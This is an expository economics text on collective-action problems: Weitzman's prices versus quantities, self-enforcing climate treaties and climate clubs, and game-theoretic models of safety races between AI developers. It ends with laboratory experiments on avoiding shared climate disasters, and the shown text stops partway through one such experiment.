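A government that knew all the costs and benefits could get the same result by taxing the chemical plant's risk or by ordering five safety measures. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to choose between a price and a limit when the government is unsure of the costs.

Suppose a regulator expects that removing the *q*th tonne of a pollutant will cost *q* dollars, but knows that every tonne is equally likely to cost $10 more or $10 less. Each tonne removed is worth $20 to the public, however many tonnes firms remove. The regulator can charge $20 for each tonne emitted, or order the removal of 20 tonnes. Under the charge, firms remove 10 tonnes if costs are high and 30 if they are low, which is the best amount in each case. Under the order, they remove 20 either way, which is too many if costs are high and too few if they are low,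 and each mistake wastes $50.

Now suppose that the value of each further tonne removed falls steeply, by $3 a tonne, and is $20 at the twentieth. The best amount to remove is then 17.5 tonnes when costs are high and 22.5 when they are low. The amount removed under the order is off by only 2.5 tonnes in either case. The charge still leads firms to remove 10 or 30 tonnes, which is off by 7.5. The loss is $12.50 under the order and $112.50 under the charge.

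Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2*C*″²

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of one more unit, which measures how unsure the regulator is about that cost. *C*″ is the rate at which that cost rises, and *B*″, which is negative, is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit falls. A price is better when the cost rises faster than the benefit falls. In the examples σ² is 100 and *C*″ is 1, so the formula gives +50 when *B*″ is 0 and −100 when *B*″ is −3.

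Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount, unless costs and benefits tend to move together. The case for a price is stronger when many firms have independent costs, since a charge leads those that can clean up cheaply to clean up more.

Weitzman did not share economists' general preference for setting prices over setting quantities. He thought an official who needs a certain number of aircraft for an emergency rescue should order that number, because offering a price might bring too few. He gave a similar warning about using prices to control pollution when a river is close to becoming unfit for swimming, because a small error then matters a great deal.

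A single year's carbon dioxide emissions add little to the stock already in the air, so Nordhaus treats the damage from each tonne as roughly constant over a short period. By Weitzman's rule, this favours a carbon price. A known tipping point nearby would favour a firm limit instead. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that the rule also applies to several governments that set their policies strategically, provided that their uncertainties are independent. Each government should compare the slopes of its own costs and benefits.

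### Treaties without an enforcer

A government that considers only its own country will set a carbon price that covers only the damage done there. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and a country bears a tenth of it, that country's best price is $2.50. Nordhaus used this reasoning to estimate how far carbon prices fall below the ideal without cooperation. If damage and emissions are both proportional to output, the average price is the ideal price multiplied by the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of world output. For ten equal countries, that sum is 10 × 0.1², so the average price is 10% of the ideal. Nordhaus estimates that the real-world figure is about 12%.

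Countries could agree to charge more, but under international law each may decline to join a treaty or withdraw from it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share a resource.

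### Why the coalition stops at three

Barrett's report for the FAO sets out the simplest case. Every country is identical and receives a net benefit of *bQ* − *cq*²/2, where *q* is its own cut in emissions and *Q* is the total cut by all countries. Each unit cut anywhere is worth *b* to every country. The next unit a country cuts costs it *cq*, so its cuts become steadily more expensive.

A country acting alone cuts emissions until the next unit of cuts costs as much as that country gains from it, so *cq* = *b* and *q* = *b*/*c*. Each member of a coalition of *k* countries counts the benefit to all *k* members, so it cuts emissions by *kb*/*c*. Countries outside the coalition still cut theirs by *b*/*c*.

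Now suppose that one member leaves:

- Its own cut falls from *kb*/*c* to *b*/*c*, which saves it *b*²(*k*² − 1)/2*c*.
- Each of the *k* − 1 remaining members now counts one country fewer and cuts *b*/*c* less.
- The total cut falls by (*k* − 1)*b*/*c* because of the leaver's own decision and by the same amount again because of the others' response. The leaver loses *b* on each unit, or 2*b*²(*k* − 1)/*c* altogether.

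Subtracting the saving from the loss gives the advantage of staying:

2*b*²(*k* − 1)/*c* − *b*²(*k*² − 1)/2*c* = *b*²(*k* − 1)(3 − *k*)/2*c*

This expression is positive for a coalition of two, zero for three and negative for anything larger. If an indifferent country joins, the coalition has three members. The number of countries in the world does not appear in the expression, and *b* and *c* do not affect its sign. Greater damage from climate change or cheaper clean energy would therefore change how much countries cut but not how many cooperate.

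Barrett worked out the payoffs for ten countries with *b* = 10 and *c* = 0.25. The table gives some of them.

| Members | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A member of a four-country coalition receives a payoff of 5,600. If it leaves and the other three remain, it receives 6,200. The incentive to leave is far greater in a treaty that includes every country, where leaving raises a country's payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. Yet every country does much better under that treaty than with no treaty.

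The stable coalition of three captures about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. With a hundred countries, the figure is about 0.1% under the same formulas.

### What the limit of three depends on

The exact size of the coalition depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. In the earlier ten-country example, where each unit cut costs a flat 0.10, it depends on how many countries must act together before their combined benefit from a cut exceeds its cost. Suppose a cut is worth 0.011 to each country instead of 0.05. Ten countries together gain 0.11 from each cut, which is more than it costs, but nine gain only 0.099, which is less. If one country left, the other nine would stop cutting, so all ten stay. But each has a net gain of only 0.01, compared with 0.40 in the original example.

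Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved a general version of this result for linear costs and benefits. Depending on the problem, cooperation can fail with only three countries or hold with 200, but the larger the possible gain from cooperation, the fewer countries can sustain it. This may help explain why so many real treaties have far more than three members, because those treaties may require little that countries would not have done anyway.

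Barrett's simple case also assumes that a country considering leaving expects everyone else to stay. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains what happens when countries look further ahead and can leave but never return. A coalition of four is unstable and will shrink to three. A member of a coalition of five can therefore foresee that if it leaves, another country will follow. In Barrett's figures, it receives 7,000 by staying and would receive 6,200 after the coalition shrank to three, so it stays. By the same logic, coalitions of 8, 13 and 20 are also stable.

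In theory, repeated interaction also helps countries cooperate. In Harstad's version of the game, full cooperation holds if any cheating would end all cooperation permanently and each country values the next period at least half as much as the present one. But carrying out this threat would also hurt the countries punishing the cheater. They would do better to forgive it and start again, and a country that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. When Barrett (1994) allowed only punishments that countries would not want to renegotiate, he still found that treaties could do little.

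Harstad and Marco Battaglini suggest a less drastic threat, based on a treaty that sets emissions but leaves investment in clean technology to each country. Countries that expect new talks soon will invest little, because a country with plenty of wind power can cut emissions cheaply and its partners will press it to cut more. If one country refuses to join, the others may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will join next time, and invest less in the meantime. The country that refused suffers from the resulting emissions, so refusing becomes less attractive. Under some conditions, this threat supports a coalition of well over three countries.

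Real countries also differ from one another, which often makes the stable coalition smaller. Payments from the countries that gain most can persuade reluctant ones to join, but Nordhaus warns that these payments give countries something new to fight over. Suppose three countries split a gain of 300 equally, and a majority can change the split. Two countries can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A different pair can then overturn that deal.

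More than one coalition can also form. In Nordhaus's version, ten identical countries form five pairs. This doubles the average carbon price, but only to a fifth of the ideal.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

All these calculations add up the countries' efforts, which suits climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that many public goods don't depend on the sum of everyone's efforts.

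The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer's example is a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. A sea wall around an island is similar if each landowner maintains one stretch, because water comes in at the lowest point. The supply of a best-shot good depends on the greatest single effort, as when a community needs one overwhelmingly important prize that any member might win. The search for a vaccine is roughly like this, because one success can serve everyone.

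Free riding is much less of a problem with weakest-link goods. Suppose the lowest contribution replaces the total in Barrett's payoff. A country that does less than the others then lowers its own benefit as well as theirs, so it gains by matching them at any level up to *b*/*c*, which is also the best level for the group. The countries still face a coordination game, though, and may settle on too little. Hirshleifer thought the weaker incentive to free ride helped to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the survival of the community may depend on everyone doing their duty.

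With a best-shot good, by contrast, each country can hope that another will make the effort, and a second success adds nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in the laboratory and found strong support for them. Free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

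Some global problems combine total-effort and best-shot features. Cutting emissions depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, but inventing a cheap substitute for coal depends mostly on the most successful effort, so a country may free ride on others for both.

### Climate clubs

A penalty like the one in the ten-country example can also keep members from leaving Barrett's coalition. With his figures, a member of a coalition of *k* countries gains 200(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) by leaving without a penalty. If each remaining member imposes a penalty slightly above 1,400 on every outsider, no member gains by leaving, even when all ten countries have joined.

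Nordhaus proposed to impose such penalties through trade. Each member of his climate club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon, using a tax or tradable permits, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He argued that a tariff based only on the carbon in traded goods would be too weak, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity.

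The club differs from Barrett's coalition in two ways. Its carbon price is fixed in advance, so members do not take on more expensive cuts each time another country joins. Its penalty also need not hurt the members who impose it. In standard trade theory, a country or group that buys enough to influence world prices can gain from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices and so bear part of the tariff.

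Nordhaus estimated the effects with a model of 15 regions, using incomes and emissions from 2011. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, all other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it would lose $1.2 billion a year by joining and gain $7.0 billion by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would gain $35.5 billion by joining and lose $8.6 billion by staying out. Most of the $35.5 billion would come from tariffs it collected from countries that had not joined, and that part would disappear if they did.

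He then tested four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0% to 10%. In every case he set the carbon price equal to the assumed global damage from a tonne of emissions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Result with tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All join at a tariff of about 2% or more |
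| $50 | 36% | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The club is therefore weakest when the damage from climate change is greatest. A large country that bears a tenth of the damage must raise its own carbon price from $2.50 to $25 if the global price is $25, and from $10 to $100 if the global price is $100. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as the carbon price increases, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. Nordhaus found that, at medium tariffs, a target of $100 produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50, because so many regions preferred to pay the penalty.

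His results also depend on outsiders not retaliating. He proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation, but that change would rely on the kind of promise that Barrett and Dannenberg distrust. He presented the club as an extended example, not a draft treaty, and warned that it could endanger a trading system that took decades to build.

### Countries with divided interests

These models treat each country as one rational actor. Harstad's chapter assumes that a benevolent decision-maker sets national policy, although Harstad calls political forces essential in the real world and deals with them elsewhere. Nordhaus likewise leaves out party politics, ideology and short-sightedness. In practice, a coal company and a farmer who fears drought want different things from a climate treaty, and the government may listen mainly to the company.

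Barrett's result holds despite part of this objection. The benefit *b* can stand for the weight a government gives to each unit cut after lobbying, and *c* for the costs it cares about. A strong coal lobby then lowers *b* or raises *c*, so every country cuts less. The largest stable coalition still has three members, because neither number affects the sign of the result. In The New York Review of Books, Nordhaus agreed that lobbying, science denial and the expense of cutting emissions slow climate policy, but he called free riding the fundamental reason.

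The defence fails if domestic politics changes more than the size of *b* and *c*. A government that gains votes by supporting solar manufacturers may cut emissions whatever other countries do. One that depends on coal producers may refuse to cut even if every other country does, and a modest tariff might not change its decision. Politics could also weaken a climate club from within, because manufacturers protected by its tariffs may prefer foreign competitors to stay outside.

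The two explanations lead to different predictions. If free riding is the main obstacle, a government's willingness to join a treaty should depend on how many others join and on what would happen if it left. If domestic groups determine the government's policy, that policy should change mainly when those groups gain or lose power.

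## Formal models of competition between AI developers

Economists' treaty models describe countries that would all gain from one another's restraint. Models of AI competition describe companies or governments that each want to build a powerful system before their rivals do. Precautions in these models correspond to emission cuts, because they slow down whoever takes them and also protect others. But the AI models also include a prize for finishing first, which changes the results considerably.

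### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

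A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The larger the maximum *µ*, the more ability matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that dropping precautions rarely changes the winner.

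Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, and suppose that neither knows any team's capability, including its own. Both start with the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by 0.01:

- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth 0, so it gains 0.01*s*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it 0.005.

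The gain is larger whenever *s* is above 0.5, so both teams cut their precautions until *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it wins half the time and, when it wins, its AI works half the time. With full precautions, each team's expected payoff would have been 0.50.

A promise of total safety would not hold by itself. If one team keeps the promise, the other does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races in three and has an expected payoff of 0.54, compared with 0.33 for the team that kept the promise.

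The ten countries deciding whether to cut emissions had a similar problem, but they held back because most of the benefit of a cut went to others. In this race, with *e* = 1, a losing team is no worse off if there is also a disaster. All of the danger comes from rivalry over the prize, and the model leaves out the public, who would suffer from a disaster without having competed.

### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

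With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, each chooses *s* = *µ*/*en*, or total safety if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals wins only one time in five, so its own carelessness seldom causes the disaster, but a small cut in safety still improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer rivals. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

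The safety levels teams choose also depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks, while stronger teams can take more precautions. In the two-team example, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The stronger team wins, and since its capability averages 2/3, its safety level averages 1/3.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to make overtaking pointless. For example, if it leads by 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the second team would have to abandon all precautions to draw level. A larger lead would allow the leader to choose a higher safety level.

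The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

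Lower enmity always helps or makes no difference, and ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Extra teams usually add danger, but the last two rows contain an exception. When ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, a disaster requires a weak winner, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. When everyone knows everything, five teams are more dangerous because the top two are likely to be close in ability.

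The harm from knowing about rivals depends partly on how much a lead in performance affects who wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn about their rivals may find that the gap is wide and compete less, or that it is narrow and drop most of their precautions. On balance, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge in their model, unless a small lead in performance made victory very likely. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which is extreme, since a company whose product is slightly worse usually keeps some customers.

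### Whether companies can agree to be careful

The teams in that race choose once and cannot bargain. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked when real companies might do better than those teams. All three worked at OpenAI, one of the companies competing to develop advanced AI.

They argued that competition over safety becomes a collective-action problem if coming first is worth more than coming second, if precautions slow a company down more than other spending would, and if the companies end up with less safety than they would like. If the last condition doesn't hold, because companies are content with the risk and only the public suffers, they have no reason to seek an agreement, and any remedy has to come from outside the industry.

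Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. It receives *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only the rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. It does better by being careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Askell and colleagues drew five factors from this comparison that make cooperation likelier:

- **High trust:** the company expects its rival to be careful (*p* is high).
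- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (*a* is high).
- **Low exposure:** being the only careful company costs little (*b* is not much worse than the alternatives).
- **Low advantage:** exploiting a careful rival brings little (*c* is low).
- **Shared downside:** both suffer if neither is careful (*d* is low).

Trust alone can fail to make companies careful. If *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, being careful leaves a company worse off by 1 whatever *p* is, even with complete trust. If liability law reduces *c* from 4 to 2, the prisoners' dilemma becomes a coordination game, as it did when the ten countries imposed penalties on outsiders. Being careful is then the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. If the companies also come to see mutual carelessness as more dangerous, and *d* falls to 0.5, the threshold drops to one third.

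Repeated dealings can have the same effect, since a company that exploits its rival can expect retaliation later. This works less well if AI advances so fast that a single lead decides the contest.

### When a laggard catches up

Askell and colleagues expected close competitors to find cooperation harder. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a close race can sometimes be safer than one with a clear leader.

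In one model, two states gain technical knowledge at unpredictable times. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a stronger version that it understands less. The stronger version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would hurt both states more than losing the race would. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

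Whether the danger rises or falls when the laggard catches up depends on enmity and on how good its existing technology is. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the laggard waits. Catching up then gives it something worth deploying, so the danger rises. But a laggard that dreads defeat and has a reasonable chance of winning will risk deploying technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the danger falls.

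Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17%, the laggard can hold back until it catches up. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and the states use safer versions if they draw level. Lowering the risk per attempt from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore increases the overall chance of a disaster. Further reductions lower it, because the states are already deploying their most powerful versions.

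These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium the model allows, and real rivals might do worse. The finding about safety research applies only if some states would otherwise have held back, so it is not an argument against making a technology safer when everyone is already using it.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prize from that of the externality. The players are three frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. Each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe caused by any company ruins all three.

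If one of the three companies finishes a month later, it loses 0.25% of the value at stake because later profits are worth less, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove, so it slows down only if a month's delay by all three would lower the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or 8.25, percentage points. A rule that slowed all three equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged, so for the industry as a whole a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay.

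| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 81% |
| Three companies, without the externality | 3.1% | 33% |
| Three companies, without the contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing either force slows the companies a great deal, because each multiplies the other's effect. Under the common rule, the most dangerous period of development lasts 69 months instead of 18.

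These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three companies would choose to spend 50%. The contest's effect looks large partly because the contest had to be strong for the model to produce such a fast race. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowered it to about 4%, and the contest's average share of the difference fell from 65% to 44%.

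One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standard, the risk is largely but not entirely structural, because a single company still makes a noticeable difference.

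In Gan's model, companies offset some of the benefit of extra safety research by racing harder. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the companies put 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common limit on speed, it fell to 4%.

This does not show how much safety spending would be best. In principle, as with the chemical plant, spending should rise until the next dollar prevents a dollar's worth of harm to everyone. The companies in Gan's model gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so if they could choose their safety budgets, they would move all the computing power used to serve customers into safety. The model also leaves out losses to people outside the industry, and its assumption about how much knowledge an extra unit of safety research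 yields is not based on measurement.

### Paying regulators to find danger

A government must detect careless companies before it can slow them. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators.

Suppose a good regulator costs 1 more to run than a poor one, which detects nothing. Companies can see which kind they face, and behave safely only under a good one. If the government pays a regulator 1.2 for catching an unsafe company, a good regulator loses 1, because the companies it supervises behave safely and it has nothing to catch. A poor one breaks even, so regulators stop investing and companies become careless again. If the government instead pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back from those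 that miss unsafe behaviour, a good regulator earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing. Many regulators, though not all, then invest in good supervision where it can change what companies do. This works only if the government checks on the regulators, so it still needs its own expertise.

Regulation can also go too far in this model, because society sometimes gains from fast and risky development. Suppose careless companies are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Once the chance of disaster exceeds one third, two companies would do better if both were careful, but without supervision they keep taking risks until it reaches about 78%. Bova and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone. Below that range, strict supervision delays useful technology for too little benefit.

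All this assumes that a disaster hurts only the company responsible. When Bova and colleagues added large harms to outsiders, for example a fifth as large as society's benefit from getting the technology quickly, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern, and larger payments and stricter detection became worthwhile. The companies behaved as before because nobody charged them for the harm. As with Pigou's factory smoke, a large externality strengthens the case for intervention but gives the company no new reason to be careful.

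### How the race differs from the emissions game

A country that cuts its emissions benefits every other country and takes no prize from them, whereas in an AI race one company's success is largely another's loss. Even a company that would bear all the harm from its own accidents may therefore take too many risks. A Pigouvian tax on the danger would correct the externality, but companies might keep much of their incentive to race unless the tax was high enough to offset the value of winning too.

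The winner of an AI race may also suffer from the disaster it causes. A country with a tenth of the world's climate damage bears a tenth of the harm from each tonne it emits, but the winning team in *Racing to the Precipice* loses everything it has won if a disaster occurs, which favours caution. Models differ on who bears the risk, however. In the race game that language models play in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), it falls only on the winner or tied winners.

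Far fewer players have to agree on AI safety than on climate policy. The simplest treaty model allowed a stable coalition of three, which would include every company in Gan's model, though the coalition's members were not competing for a prize. Having fewer players also makes it easier to notice who has broken an agreement. But if any one company can cause a catastrophe, safety is partly a weakest-link good, so a single reckless newcomer could undo the others' work.

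Another difference from climate policy is that a method for making one company's AI safer can also protect a rival's system at little extra cost, whereas one country's emissions cuts do not make its neighbour's power stations cleaner. Companies that fear one another's accidents therefore have a reason to share such methods. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The drawback of sharing safety methods, as Stafford and colleagues found, is that a rival with a somewhat safer system may decide to use it sooner.

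In Gan's model, if every company immediately published the discoveries that make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Companies would still compete to some extent if they delayed publishing even briefly or kept some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use whatever was published.

### Reasons for a company to be careful on its own

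Many industries reward speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of medicines, where an early launch is valuable but regulation, lawsuits and customers make carelessness expensive. Companies also have reputations to protect. The first company to enter a market does not always win it, because later ones can learn from its research and mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

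Liability would make the two-team race much safer. If the winner must pay 0.5 when its AI causes a disaster, the same calculation gives a safety level of about 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. With a payment of 1, both teams choose total safety.

For this to work, the company must be able to pay, and a court must still exist to make it pay. Customers must be able to judge how safe a product is before they buy it, or learn from failures small enough to survive. Askell and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for advanced AI, which even its developers only partly understand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace. The market therefore protects people better against a chatbot that gives customers bad advice than against a gradual loss of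 trust in everything they read.

A company also has a private reason for caution if it expects a disaster to destroy its own business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the leading system gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

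Suppose safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, and the risk is constant whenever the leading system is ahead of it. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety adds 10 percentage points a year to the growth of its profits. If its rival races too, the rival's progress takes away 5 of those points. Their formulas then give three outcomes:

| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What the firms may do |
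|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race; they cannot keep to a safe pace permanently |
| 5% to 10% | Either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Keep to a safe pace if they start level with safety; racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

Between 5% and 10%, the firms face something like a coordination game. Both may prefer the safe pace, but the leader gains little by slowing down if its rival will overtake it. Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. In part of this range, a long enough delay in the rival's response makes the safe pace impossible to sustain.

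*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which even an enormous disaster need not deter companies from trying to win, because each faces the same risk whether it wins or loses. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each company loses 1,000, whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 100 − 100 = 0 and the loser's is −100, so winning is better by 100. If each company would lose 10,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −900 and −1,000, and winning is still better by 100.

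Whether the cancellation occurs depends on what happens when one company stops. If its rival will build the same system just as dangerously, stopping protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses can reduce the danger, because its rival needs time to catch up and may also slow down once it has. A company's private caution is therefore strongest when it has a clear lead and expects its rivals to follow its example.

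Even then, the company weighs only its own losses. At a risk of 4% a year, the two firms in the example would race, because for them faster growth outweighs the chance of losing everything. Over ten years, the public would face about a one-in-three chance of disaster.

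## Laboratory experiments on preventing a shared disaster

The models described so far predict what self-interested players will do, and economists test such predictions by paying people to play games. Participants keep what they earn, so free riding brings them real money. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 such studies about climate change. In the most common design, used in 67 of them, a group must reach a target together or everyone risks a loss.

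### Six players and a climate account

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original version of the experiment in 2008. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account and then sees what the others gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they all lose their savings with a probability they know from the start.

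If every player pays a fair share of €20, or €2 a round, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player's average earnings depend on the risk of disaster.

| Chance of disaster if the group misses the target | Earnings if all pay a fair share | Average earnings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

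At a risk of 10%, it is reasonable for a group to miss the target, because preventing the disaster costs more than it is worth. Surprisingly, half of the groups also missed the target at a risk of 90%, even though reaching it would have made every member much better off.

Ordinary free riding does not fully explain this. If the other five players have paid their shares, the sixth does better by paying too, because keeping all €40 would mean a 90% chance of losing it. Everyone paying a fair share is therefore an equilibrium, and so is nobody paying, so the game is one of coordination.

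But the group can reach €120 in many other ways. If one player gives nothing and the other five give €24 each, the five still end with €16, far more than the €4 they could expect if they also gave nothing. Each player therefore has a reason to give little in the early rounds and hope that the others will give more. If too many do so, the group runs out of rounds before it reaches €120.

### Rich players, poor players and pledges

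In Milinski's game, all players start with the same amount. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) gave some players an advantage, as industrialised countries have from their past emissions. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg and set the risk at 50%. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal version, every player paid €2 a round. In the unequal version, three "rich" players paid nothing and still had €40 after round three, while three "poor" players paid €4 a round and had €28 left. In both versions, each group's account then held €36.

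If all the players in an unequal group then paid €2 a round, the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14. If they all stopped paying, the rich would end with €20 on average and the poor still with €14. Splitting the remaining cost equally therefore left the poor no better off on average than if everyone stopped paying, so they had a financial reason to help only if the rich paid more than an equal share.

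Before round four and again after round seven, some groups could also make nonbinding pledges about how much they would give.

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups per version, chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one from two to six about 8.5% of the time, even if pledges made no difference to unequal groups. The students largely kept their pledges, which is further reason to think that the pledges helped. In the last three rounds, groups with an unequal start promised €32.60 on average and paid €31.80.

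In round four, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in the unequal groups that succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each contributed about €20. In the failing groups, the poor had contributed €18.17 and the rich only €12.83. Ninety percent of the poor, but only 62% of the rich, thought the rich should pay more in the later rounds.

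### When nobody knows where the danger lies

These players knew exactly how much they needed to raise. Governments do not know how much warming would cause an ice sheet to collapse, and AI developers do not know how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this threshold uncertainty, or not knowing at what point gradual change becomes catastrophic.

Players were in groups of ten, and each had €20 in savings and another €11 to spend on chips, which stood for emissions cuts. A cheap chip cost €0.10 and paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, so it worked like a cut in the earlier ten-country example. A costly chip paid the same but cost €1. Each player could buy up to ten of each kind. If the group bought too few chips, a disaster cost each player €15.

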